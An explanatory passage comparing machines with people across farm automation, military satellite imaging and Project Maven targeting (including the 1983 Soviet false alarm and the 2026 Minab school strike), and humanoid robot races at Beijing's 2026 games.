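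All these trials compare the sprayer with blanket spraying, so they don't show whether it recognises weeds better than a person does. A person with a hoe could probably tell weeds from soybeans at least as well, but could not inspect more than 2,500 square feet per second, as Deere says the sprayer does.

Laser weeders kill weeds with heat instead of herbicide. Cameras locate each weed's growing point, mirrors aim a laser at it, and a short pulse destroys the tissue. Carbon Robotics, an American maker, claimed that the 30-laser model it launched in 2022 could kill 200,000 weeds an hour while covering up to two acres. At that rate, each laser has about half a second per weed. A machine working at both maximums would be clearing about 25 weeds per square metre, so it would have to slow down in a weedier field. These are the company's own best-case figures. The dealers' estimate of 2% for robotic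 weeding probably understates the use of laser weeders, because it covers only field crops and most buyers of laser weeders have been vegetable growers.

### Tractors without drivers

A driverless tractor adds obstacle detection to automatic steering. With the system that John Deere introduced in 2022, a person takes the tractor to the field, starts it from a phone and leaves. When the software detects an obstacle in images from cameras around the cab, the tractor stops and sends pictures to a person, who decides what to do. Deere's next version, announced in 2025, has 16 cameras. The first job for these machines was tillage, which means pulling an implement up and down an empty field.

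A driverless grain cart's task is somewhat harder, because it must drive beside a moving combine and collect the grain. The dealers estimated that farmers used such carts on 5% of acres in 2025, up from none in 2021.

In the 2026 survey, about half of dealers thought automation would make spraying and fertilising more accurate, but fewer than a third thought it would reduce the labour they needed for that work (CropLife, 2026). Tractors and combines had already eliminated most of the labour in growing grain. Better steering saves seed and fuel, but it does not reduce wages while the machine still needs someone in the cab.

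### Picking soft fruit

A combine can cut every plant in a wheat field at the same moment. A strawberry picker has to take the ripe berries and leave the green ones, often on the same stem, and come back a few days later. For a robot this creates several difficulties:

- Leaves and other berries hide the fruit, and moving a leaf may move the berry too.
- Ripeness shows mainly as colour, which looks different in sun, in shade and under cloud.
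- The berries are soft and vary in size and shape, so a grip that holds one may bruise the next.
- The arm has to reach the stem without damaging its neighbours.

A harvesting robot has to locate a fruit and then detach it, and errors at either stage reduce the harvest. In *Harvesting Robots for High-value Crops* (2014), Bac, van Henten and colleagues reviewed 50 projects from three decades, none of which had reached the market. On average, the robots located 85% of the fruit and detached 75% of what they tried to pick. Multiplying the two gives 64%, close to the 66% average harvest success reported in the review. The robots took an average of 33 seconds to pick one fruit and damaged about 5% of the fruit.

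Later robots were much faster. In *An Autonomous Strawberry-Harvesting Robot* (2020), Xiong, Ge and colleagues tested one on strawberries grown on raised tables. It picked between 50% and 97% of its targets at the first attempt, and between 75% and 100% when allowed a second, depending on how the berries were growing. It could not pick a berry surrounded by obstacles. Each pick took 6.1 seconds with one arm, or 4.6 seconds with two. A good human picker might gather 25 kilograms an hour, or about one 20-gram berry every 2.9 seconds. That figure includes walking and packing, while the robot's times cover only the arm's movement.

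In *Development of a Sweet Pepper Harvesting Robot* (2020), Arad, Balendonck and colleagues measured how crop conditions affected a robot's harvest in a commercial greenhouse. Sweet peppers are firmer than berries but also grow behind leaves. The robot harvested 61% of the peppers in the conditions that suited it best and 18% in the crop as it normally grew, taking about 24 seconds per pepper.

Vision software has improved greatly since these trials, so they cannot show what the best picking robot of 2026 can do. They are better evidence of how strongly a robot's success can depend on where the fruit hangs. Picking fruit looks simple but is hard for robots, which fits Moravec's paradox.

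Company failures are weaker evidence, because a start-up with a good robot can still run out of money. Abundant Robotics, whose machine sucked apples off the tree through a vacuum tube, took part in a commercial harvest in New Zealand in 2019 and closed in 2021. The company blamed a lack of market traction during the pandemic. The indoor farming company Bowery Farming bought the strawberry-robot developer Traptic in 2022 and shut down in 2024, when high energy costs and a shortage of investment were hurting indoor farms. Poor picking may have contributed to either closure.

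Demand for workers is a broader measure. The US Department of Labor approved about 48,000 temporary farm jobs for foreign workers under the H-2A visa programme in the 2005 fiscal year and about 385,000 in 2024. Hired employment in American agriculture rose from 1.07 million jobs in 2010 to 1.18 million in 2024, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Employment in U.S. agriculture grew 10 percent between 2010 and 2024* (2025). Crop support services, which include labour contractors, accounted for 48,400 of the added jobs.

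Cheap mechanical fruit picking would probably reduce these numbers, but other factors affect them too. Growers turned to visas because fewer unauthorised migrants were arriving to do farm work. The visa figures also count approved jobs, which growers do not always fill. The employment figures include livestock, which added about 42,000 jobs, and custom harvesting, where crews travel from farm to farm with combines.

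### Fields and plants that suit machines

Growers have sometimes solved the picking problem by changing the plant. In the 1950s and 1960s, the plant breeder Jack Hanna and the engineer Coby Lorenzen, both at the University of California, Davis, developed a tomato and a harvester to work together. Hanna's tomatoes were firm enough to survive the machine and ripened at nearly the same time, so Lorenzen's harvester could cut the whole plant and shake off the fruit without searching for ripe tomatoes one by one. This worked for canning, where a few dents don't matter, but shoppers are less willing to accept damage in fresh strawberries.

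Breeders also adapted many crops to machines. Alston and Pardey list uniform ripening and fruit that withstands mechanical handling among the traits that made plants suitable. The average American farm went from producing about five commodities in 1900 to about one in 2000, which Dimitri and colleagues attribute to the efficiency of concentrating on fewer products and to farm policies that made doing so less risky. A farm that grows one crop in straight rows is closer to the controlled setting of a factory than one that raises several crops and livestock.

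Labour fell most in turkey production. A hundredweight of turkey took 31.4 hours of labour in 1910–14 and 0.2 hours in 1982–86, a 157-fold reduction and far more than for corn. Large poultry operations use purpose-built housing, selectively bred birds, standard feed and medicines, so their machines have to handle very little variation.

Newer machines also depend on the layout of the field. John Deere says a 2025 software update extended See & Spray to corn rows 20 inches apart or wider. Countryman's *John Deere unveils next-generation tech* reports that the company now offers it for wheat, barley, canola, cotton, corn and soybeans. See & Spray would probably rate G.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the grade for a set of related tasks.

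People also redesign their surroundings for themselves. Farmers planted in rows long before tractors, and raised strawberry tables spare human backs. A prepared field therefore does not cancel a machine's achievement, but it is important to measure how much performance drops without the preparation. The pepper robot's success rate fell by more than two-thirds in the normal crop, while an experienced person would probably work more slowly there but still find most of the peppers. Machines are in some ways getting better at handling variety. A sprayer that can tell weeds from soybeans, for example, can work in more varied conditions than one that works only on bare ground.

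### Prices and wages

Adoption records measure what farmers buy, which depends on a machine's cost as well as its ability. Suppose a strawberry robot takes 6.1 seconds to pick each 20-gram berry, so it picks about 12 kilograms an hour, while a person picks 25. If the person costs $20 an hour, each kilogram costs 80 cents to pick. The robot is cheaper only if buying, repairing and supervising it costs less than about $9.40 an hour. If wages doubled, that limit would rise to nearly $19, and growers might buy thousands of robots that were no better at picking than before.

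Camera spraying has a similar threshold. John Deere charges $5 for each in-crop acre the machine leaves unsprayed, so a farmer whose herbicide costs less than $5 an acre has little reason to use it, however accurate it is. In 2025, 55% of dealers agreed that pressure on farm income was limiting their customers' use of precision services, compared with 32% who agreed that customers lacked confidence in the advice from the data.

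## Military satellites and the interpretation of what they see

Military satellites detect things that nobody could see unaided from space, but a person or a program then has to work out what those things are, and mistakes can kill people. A yield monitor has the same limitation, since it can map the poor corner of a field but cannot explain why it is poor. A machine can be superhuman at collecting signals and still interpret them badly, because these are separate tasks.

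### Fine detail

Light spreads slightly as it passes through an opening, so even a perfect telescope blurs a point into a small disc. This spreading, called diffraction, limits the smallest angle at which a telescope can separate two points:

angle in radians ≈ 1.22 × wavelength / mirror width

In green light, which has a wavelength of about 550 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a mirror 2.4 metres wide can at best resolve an angle of 0.28 millionths of a radian. From a height of 300 kilometres, that corresponds to about 8 centimetres on the ground. A good human eye resolves about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. From the same height it could not separate points closer than about 87 metres, so it might make out a stadium but not a bus.

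The telescope is about 1,000 times sharper than the eye, almost entirely because its mirror is 800 times wider than a 3-millimetre pupil. A pupil of that width has a diffraction limit of about 0.8 arcminutes, so the eye is already nearly as sharp as its size allows.

It is a reasonable guess that the largest American spy satellites have mirrors 2.4 metres wide, because the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs them, gave NASA two unused telescopes of that size in 2012. The resolution of 8 centimetres is a theoretical best, and turbulent air makes real images blurrier. The camera also has to compensate for the satellite's motion, which is about 7 metres over the ground during an exposure of a thousandth of a second.

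| System | What it detects | Finest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human eye at 300 km | light | 87 m (calculated) |
| WorldView Legion, from the American company Vantor (formerly Maxar) | light | about 30 cm per pixel |
| Pléiades Neo, from Airbus | light | 30 cm per pixel |
| Umbra (American) and ICEYE (Finnish) satellites | radar echoes | 16 cm |
| Large American spy satellite | light | secret; outsiders estimate about 10 cm |

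The estimate in the last row comes from a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad that President Trump posted online in August 2019. Amateur satellite watchers used the viewing angle and shadows to match the photograph to the satellite USA 224, and estimated that it showed details of about 10 centimetres or finer.

Satellite companies usually quote resolution as the width of ground that one pixel covers, which can differ from the smallest distance at which two points can be told apart. WorldView-3, a commercial satellite launched in 2014, has pixels of 31 centimetres, but diffraction limits its 1.1-metre mirror to distinguishing points about 38 centimetres apart from its height of 617 kilometres. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a person seen from above is about two pixels wide.

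### Radar through cloud and darkness

An ordinary photograph needs daylight and a clear sky. A radar satellite illuminates the ground with microwaves a few centimetres long, which pass through cloud and work equally well at night.

Such long waves ought to give a very coarse picture. If the waves are 3 centimetres long and the antenna is 5 metres wide, diffraction spreads the beam over more than 3 kilometres of ground at a distance of 500 kilometres. Synthetic aperture radar gets round this by using the satellite's own motion:

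1. The satellite sends out thousands of pulses a second as it flies, and keeps the beam on the same area.
2. It records the strength and precise timing of every echo.
3. Software combines the echoes as if one enormous antenna, as long as the path the satellite has flown, had received them all.

The detail along the direction of flight is then roughly:

resolution ≈ wavelength × distance / (2 × length of path)

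To separate points 25 centimetres apart in this example, the satellite has to collect echoes along 30 kilometres of its orbit, which takes about four seconds.

A radar image shows how strongly surfaces reflect microwaves, so it looks odd to an untrained person. Calm water and smooth concrete appear black because they reflect the pulse away from the satellite, while metal vehicles and the corners of buildings appear bright. The software also forms the image as if nothing in the scene were moving, so a moving train appears beside its track. An analyst has to know this to locate the train correctly.

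### Heat from missile launches

A rising missile leaves a plume of hot gas that shines strongly in infrared, which the human eye cannot see. American warning satellites scan for these plumes from geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator and can view more than a third of the Earth's surface.

Missile-warning satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, detect the heat of a missile's exhaust plume. At a typical plume wavelength of 2.7 micrometres, a telescope half a metre wide could not separate points less than about 240 metres apart from that height, so the missile appears as a moving point. Computers compare the point's brightness and track with those of known missiles, and can estimate the missile's type and general direction. Nobody can tell from the heat what the missile carries or why someone launched it.

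### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, was supposed to pass such warnings up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm instead. Had he passed the warning on, his superiors would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

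The satellites had detected real light, but the software wrongly classified the bright points as missiles. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a glancing angle, so that a rising plume would stand out against the dark of space. According to the usual explanation, the sun, a satellite and some high cloud lined up that night so that sunlight reflected off the cloud into the sensor.

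Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since an attack with five would leave the Soviet Union able to hit back. He also knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. The ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, did not confirm the launches. The warning software had no information about how a nuclear war was likely to begin or about its own unreliability.

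This case does not show that people are reliably better at such judgements. Petrov said he had been far from certain, and another officer might have passed the warning on. His argument about numbers would have failed on 9 November 1979, when American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. The officers on duty rejected that alarm after checking the satellites and radars, which showed no launches. In both cases, evidence from outside the system that raised the alarm was important.

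### Missile sites in southeastern China

Software has improved greatly at recognising objects since 1983. A test from the University of Missouri is now old, but it remains useful because it measured both the software and the people using it. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, looked for the places from which China can launch missiles at aircraft. These sites are typically rings of four to six launch pads, and the ones in the study were up to about 250 metres across. The search worked as follows:

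1. The team trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on pictures of 94 Chinese sites outside the search area. They shifted, mirrored and rotated the pictures to make almost 900,000 examples, and added millions of pictures of nearby land without a site.
2. They cut satellite images of 88,640 square kilometres, an area a little smaller than Portugal, into 19.7 million overlapping squares. The network flagged about 9,300 squares with at least 99% confidence.
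3. A second program grouped neighbouring flags into about 2,100 candidate sites and ranked them.
4. A person looked at each candidate and accepted or rejected it.

The area contained 16 real sites, including two that were missing from the open-source list the team started with. For comparison, other people searched the same region entirely by eye.

| | Search by eye | Review of the software's candidates |
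|---|---|---|
| People | three students with about 700 hours' experience of satellite images | four people with no experience |
| Average time per person | 57 hours | 42 minutes |
| Sites found, out of 16 | 15, 12 and 14 | 15, 15, 11 and 14 |
| False finds, whole group | 2 | 3 |

The novices were 81 times faster than the students and about equally accurate, but that ratio leaves out about 13 hours of computing. With that time included, the assisted search took roughly 14 hours instead of 57, which is only four times faster, although nobody had to watch the computers. Training the network had taken another 23 hours, but the team would not have to repeat the training for every search in the same region.

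The network's accuracy was 98.2% on test pictures not used in training. This figure averages its success rates on pictures with a site and pictures without one. No reviewer could have found all 16 sites, because the candidate list contained only 15. The network had detected the missing site with 99.999% confidence, but the grouping program discarded it because no neighbouring square had a flag.

Marcum and colleagues also trained a network on sites from around the world. It scored 96.6% on a worldwide test, less than the Chinese network scored on Chinese sites, even though it had more than 20 times as many real examples. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of sites worldwide. The tests used different pictures, so the scores are not directly comparable, but specialisation seems to partly explain the Chinese network's higher accuracy.

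The speed comparison has two limitations. The "analysts" were mostly students, and professionals might have searched faster by eye. Missile sites are also large and distinctive. Curt Davis, who co-wrote the study, told the journalist Jeremy Hsu that smaller objects such as mobile launchers and military vehicles would be much harder to find because they cover fewer pixels. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes how the same group later tried combining detections of a site's separate parts according to their positions.

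A correct detection did not show whether a site was active or what it was for. The training pictures included both active and inactive sites, because it is often impossible to tell them apart from a single image. Crews move launchers between sites or hide them in nearby buildings, so an empty launch pad may belong to a working unit. One of the two newly found sites had its pads in a semicircle facing east, and the researchers inferred that it very likely held long-range missiles to defend the airspace over the Taiwan Strait. To infer this, they needed a map and some knowledge of Chinese politics, neither of which the network had.

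### Rare targets and false alarms

Only 15 of the roughly 2,100 candidates were real, or about one in 140. Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare, so this low rate is not strong evidence of a poor detector.

Suppose a satellite's images are divided into a million tiles, 100 of which contain a missile site. Detection software finds 98% of the sites and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tiles.

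| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles with a site | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Tiles without a site | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Of about 1,098 flags, 98 are right, so a flag has only a 9% chance of marking a real site. Yet the software labels 99.9% of all tiles correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be useless, but it would label 99.99% correctly. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a search for something rare unless it is reported with the false-alarm rate and the number of real targets.

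The software is still valuable in this example, because checking 1,098 tiles is much easier than checking a million. The danger comes from acting on a flag without checking it. A second detector with the same error rates would cut the false alarms from about 1,000 to one and keep 96 of the real sites, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's. If one program mistakes a quarry for a missile site, another may well do the same. Soviet ground radar was a good check on the satellites in 1983 because sunlight on clouds could not cause it to give a false alarm.

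Test figures can also be a poor guide to false alarms in a real search. At the 99% confidence setting, the Missouri network wrongly flagged 1.6% of the test pictures without a site. At that rate it would have produced about 315,000 false flags in the full search, but it produced fewer than 9,300. The ordinary landscape was apparently easier to classify than the test pictures, which all came from within a few kilometres of known sites. In another region, test figures could just as easily underestimate the number of false alarms.

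### What Maven automates

The best-known military system of this kind is Project Maven. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 because drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it, according to Shelby Pierson's *Sensing the Threat* (2026). Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. She writes that sensors now generate more imagery in a day than American analysts processed in a year of the Cold War.

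The name Maven now refers to two related systems. NGA Maven is a set of computer vision models that find and label objects in images and video, and the agency has run it since January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, shows such detections and other intelligence on a shared map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, described it in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* as a kind of Google Earth for war. The system also helps staff select targets and pair them with weapons.

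Pierson says that computer vision has proved effective at change detection, which is comparing new images of a place with older ones and flagging the differences, and at following ships, vehicles and launchers over time. NGA also buys detections from companies. In June 2025 it gave Maxar a contract to identify aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at sites around the world within hours of the images being taken (Taylor, 2025, *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*).

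Use of the system has grown quickly. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024, and Manson reported more than 25,000 Maven Smart System accounts in 2026. But Pierson writes that, as of January 2026, American analysts still did most of this work by hand and treated the software's output as advice.

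Most of the published evidence on performance concerns volume and speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said in Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* that computer vision had helped analysts get through 40% more imagery in a year. He also told a conference that one unit in an exercise had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025).

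Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made a much larger claim. By his account, 50 to 100 people needed six months to prepare about 1,000 targets for the second Gulf War, while in the 2026 war with Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. That would cut the labour per target by a factor of 1,300 to 2,600. Sankar said the aim was to make service members "superhuman". His figures come from the company that sells the system, and they don't measure how many of the targets were correct.

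### Measured accuracy, snow and scrub

Public measurements of Maven's accuracy are scarce and mostly old. The best comparison with people is from 2024, when Bloomberg, as relayed by the news distributor Nordot, reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. In snow, Maven's figure fell to 30%. The figures don't include a false-alarm rate, so it's impossible to tell from them how many of the reported tanks were real.

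Differences in terrain had caused trouble from the start. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that in December 2017, a week into Maven's first combat trial, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, said in a news report reposted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017) that the real location differed from the training videos, with more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. His team therefore spent the first five days of a deployment adjusting the algorithm. The 80% covers easier categories than tanks, so the lower figure from 2024 does not mean that Maven got worse.

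Manson describes an early Microsoft model that could not reliably tell finer categories apart, partly because an object might cover as few as three pixels. Microsoft reduced the task to two labels, "people" and "vehicles", although the aim had been to distinguish men, women and children. Experienced drone watchers could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries. Manson stresses that the early model does not represent current ones, which improved considerably while the US was helping Ukraine from 2022. In one instance, Ukrainian forces received a US report of a mobile missile launcher and hit the target 18 minutes later.

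The newest evidence gives no percentages. GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*, from 2026, still says that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another, as programs trained in games and simulations often do. NGA claims progress in improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it is unclear from the wording whether the models have already reached that level. The claim does not meet the standard used here for superhuman performance, which requires a stated task and conditions, because NGA does not specify the objects, the weather, or the people it used for comparison.

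Pierson argues that the technology is mature and that institutions are holding it back. Her case is good for finding changes over large areas, where nobody could look at all the pictures. But her own account of targeting also describes a technical difficulty. For general analysis it may be enough to know that an object is a tank, but an attack may require distinguishing a T-72 from a T-90, two similar Russian-designed tanks. Armies also modify and camouflage their equipment, so a model trained on a fixed set of pictures soon goes out of date.

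### From an object to a target

Recognising a vehicle is much easier than knowing who is in it. Whitworth made this point when he said that telling a combatant from a non-combatant takes "layers" of data (Defense One, 2025).

In October 2019, while American special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the Maven software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, and a third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. The software was better than people at noticing the vehicle, but if Barakat is right, the decision to attack rested on a wrong guess about the passengers.

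A more serious failure occurred even though the target was clearly visible. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. US databases listed the place as a military site, which it had once been. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, describes a 2018 commercial satellite image that already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

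An intelligence analyst interpreted the pictures correctly and noted the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several times in the following years without updating that database.

Staff then entered the site, along with other candidates, in the Maven Smart System, which listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users apparently expected the system to flag outdated records or contradictions, although Torpey reports that it is not clear why. The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials who described the Pentagon's investigation blamed this pace, old intelligence, heavy reliance on AI and cuts to the teams that protect civilians.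 US Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. After the strike, the company added features that check the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and these have reportedly found some anomalies. Such software might have prevented the attack by comparing an old database entry with newer images and a public map, whereas a sharper camera would have made no difference.

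### What outsiders cannot check

Diffraction limits the detail that a mirror of a given size can resolve, so outsiders can estimate the sharpness of a spy satellite's pictures quite well. They have no comparable way to judge how well those pictures are interpreted. An independent check of Maven would require the test images, the correct answers, the false-alarm rates and human analysts' scores on the same images, but NGA's public account includes none of these. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes the agency's accreditation programme for computer vision models, a 90-day process in which companies can have their algorithms validated, but passing shows the public only that a model met the agency's standard.

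Most of what is known about the Minab strike comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon's full report had been nearly complete for several months by September 2026, but the military had not released it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The military also did not publish the results of a second review of the 2019 attack in Syria.

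Casualty records from Somalia cannot show whether Maven made US strikes more or less deadly to civilians, or had no effect. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the monitoring group Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes there in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike, which does not fit the hope that AI would make attacks more precise. But President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, so the rise cannot be attributed to Maven.

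Pierson writes that classification rules routinely keep software developers from getting the images they need to retrain their models when an adversary changes its equipment or camouflage.

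## Races and matches between people and machines

Outsiders can check a race far more easily than they can check military software. A person and a machine attempt the same task in public, under written rules, and someone records the time or the score. Few of the factory and farm figures allow such a clean comparison. The weakness of a contest is that its rules determine what the result measures, so it matters what the organisers equalised between the two sides, such as sensors, reaction time or information, and what they arranged in advance.

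### Robot runners in Beijing

In August 2026 Beijing hosted the second World Humanoid Robot Games, where 2,056 robots from 666 teams competed in 51 events, according to Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). In the track events robots raced only one another, so comparisons with people rely on world records that athletes set years earlier on other tracks. Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, beat the men's world records at three distances, as Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) reports. Speeds in the table are distance divided by time.

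| Distance | Tiangong Ultra | Men's world record | Robot's average speed | Record holder's average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s (Usain Bolt, 2009) | 11.6 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s (Wayde van Niekerk, 2016) | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s (Hicham El Guerrouj, 1998) | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s |

The robot's lead is largest in the longest race because its speed falls by only 8% between 100 and 1,500 metres, while the human record holders' speed falls by 30%.

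The first six robots in the 1,500 metres all beat El Guerrouj's time, according to Beijing News' *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026). At the first Games, in 2025, the winning times were 21.50 seconds for 100 metres and more than six and a half minutes for 1,500 metres, which many schoolchildren could beat. With progress this fast, any list of what these robots cannot do may soon be out of date.

### How Tiangong Ultra beat the sprint record

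Part of the explanation is that muscles pull on bones through tendons, while an electric motor at a joint produces rotation directly and can deliver its power faster. Even the best sprinters also tire in the last 20 metres. Tiangong Ultra did not appear to slow down, according to the experts in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026).

Bolt took 41 steps in his record race, while Tiangong Ultra appears to have taken more than 50 in its 9.39-second run at the opening ceremony. Excluding the time before each started moving, Bolt took about 4.3 steps a second and the robot about 6. Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, thought the short steps helped with balance, since a robot that strides too widely will fall.

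Engineers had also removed parts that a sprinter does not need. Scott Walter, research director at the investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science that the record-breaking robots had fewer joints in the arms, hips and ankles, and no wrists or hands. Weight at the end of a limb is especially costly, because its resistance to being swung grows with the square of its distance from the joint:

moment of inertia = mass × distance²

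A robot's half-kilogram hand is four times as hard to swing at 60 centimetres from the shoulder as it would be at 30 centimetres, so removing the hand helps the robot run better but leaves it unable to pick anything up.

The robot and Bolt ran the same distance, but very little else about the comparison was equal. No rule limited the robot to a human's weight, power or limb length. Taishan Sports, which supplied the equipment, also changed the track's surface material to suit heavy robots and put impact mats at the end of the sprint lanes, according to Global Times' *Robot archer lights up ‘Zhixin’ as 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games open* (2026).

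The 2026 rules required robots to be fully autonomous, with no remote control, in every track and competitive event except the two obstacle races. In 2025 Tiangong Ultra had followed the lines on the track, but in 2026 it stayed in its lane by working out its position on a map (Beijing News). This is an advance, though tractors with automatic steering do a similar task. The developers tuned the robot separately for each distance, to accelerate quickly over 100 metres and to take bends fast in the longer races.

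### Starting, stopping and taking turns

Tiangong Ultra stood still for almost a second at the start of its 9.39-second run, apparently because it had failed to detect the starting signal, whereas Bolt reacted in 0.146 seconds. Iain Hunter, a sport scientist with USA Track and Field, estimated that Bolt would have passed the five-metre mark nearly two seconds ahead of the robot. The robot's time includes the delay, so it won despite the slow start and could finish even sooner if its makers fixed the problem.

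The champion could not stop safely either. After the final, it and several other robots crashed into a padded barrier, some gave off sparks, and staff sprayed the fallen machines with fire extinguishers, according to ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Stretchers carried most of the runners away. The crashes did not affect the result, because a sprint ends at the finish line. If the rules had required each runner to stop within 20 metres and walk back, the robots would have had to run more slowly or have better brakes.

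The robots could cope with some surprises. Global Times' *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (2026) reports that the Tiangong robot tripped over a rival lying on the track in the 400-metre final, but regained its balance and won in 38.15 seconds.

Running together was much harder for the robots. The 4 × 100-metre relay had no baton, and two robots only had to overlap within a 30-metre zone. Even so, only one of the 22 teams that entered completed a valid race, according to *看机器人表演“无实物”接力赛* (王, 魏 and 张, 2026), a report for Chinese state television. That team, Tiangong, won the final in 2 minutes 20.79 seconds.

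One Tiangong robot had run the same distance alone in 38.15 seconds, so the team of four took 3.7 times as long. People are faster in a relay, and the men's record of 36.84 seconds is quicker than anyone has run 400 metres alone. A member of the Tiangong team told Global Times that the robots could easily collide on a track 2.1 metres wide if they followed preset paths at high speed. The same article gives the relay time as 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, but *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) confirms that this was the winning time in the 400-metre obstacle race the day before.

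The obstacle race also shows how much the flat track helped. 吳 reports in *天工機械人運動會亮眼* that a smaller model, Tiangong Omni, won it after crossing slopes, a seesaw and swinging tyres and crawling under a low net. The same model had won the small-robot 400 metres on the flat in 45.66 seconds, so the obstacles made it five and a half times slower. People would slow down too, but none tried the course.

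### The high jump and the weightlifting

The robots' high jump was a different event from the human one, although news reports listed it among the human records that robots had broken. Javier Sotomayor set the human record of 2.45 metres in 1993 with a curved run-up, a take-off from one foot and a backward roll over the bar. The robots jumped from a standing start. Tiangong Ultra reached 2.88 metres at the opening ceremony, and the winning mark in the competition was 3.40 metres.

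Jumping high from a standstill is harder than jumping with a run-up, because the jumper cannot convert forward speed into lift. The best human standing high jumps are about 1.9 metres, so the robot's lead would be larger if it were compared with those. But the robot may not have had to clear a bar. The organisers gave its first mark as 288.43 centimetres, which suggests that they measured the height it reached, and that figure would depend on which part of its body they measured.

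Compared with people, the robots did worse at weightlifting than in the sprint. The winning robot lifted 16 kilograms, one kilogram more than the starting weight, according to CCTV News' *视频丨首个人形机器人举重冠军诞生* (2026). Most healthy adults can lift that much, and factory arms lift far more. Unlike a factory arm bolted to the floor, a two-legged robot has to keep its balance and hold the weight in its hands. Someone who saw only the sprint would probably have guessed that the robots were strong too.

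### The half marathon of April 2026

On 19 April 2026 a robot called Lightning, from the smartphone maker Honor, won a half marathon for humanoids in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The men's world record, which Jacob Kiplimo had set in Lisbon a month earlier, was 57 minutes 20 seconds (Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026)). Lightning averaged 7.0 metres a second, compared with 6.1 for Kiplimo.

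The winner reportedly steered itself. Another Honor robot, under remote control, reportedly crossed the line first, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the scoring favoured robots that navigated alone. The winner's 50:26 is therefore the right time to compare with a person's. Following a closed route that the team knows beforehand is still an easy kind of navigation, and the robots had a separate course from the human runners.

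Batteries and heat matter more over this distance than in a sprint. A robot can run out of charge or overheat, though it does not tire as muscle does. Lightning's average speed at this distance was about a third lower than Tiangong Ultra's over 1,500 metres.

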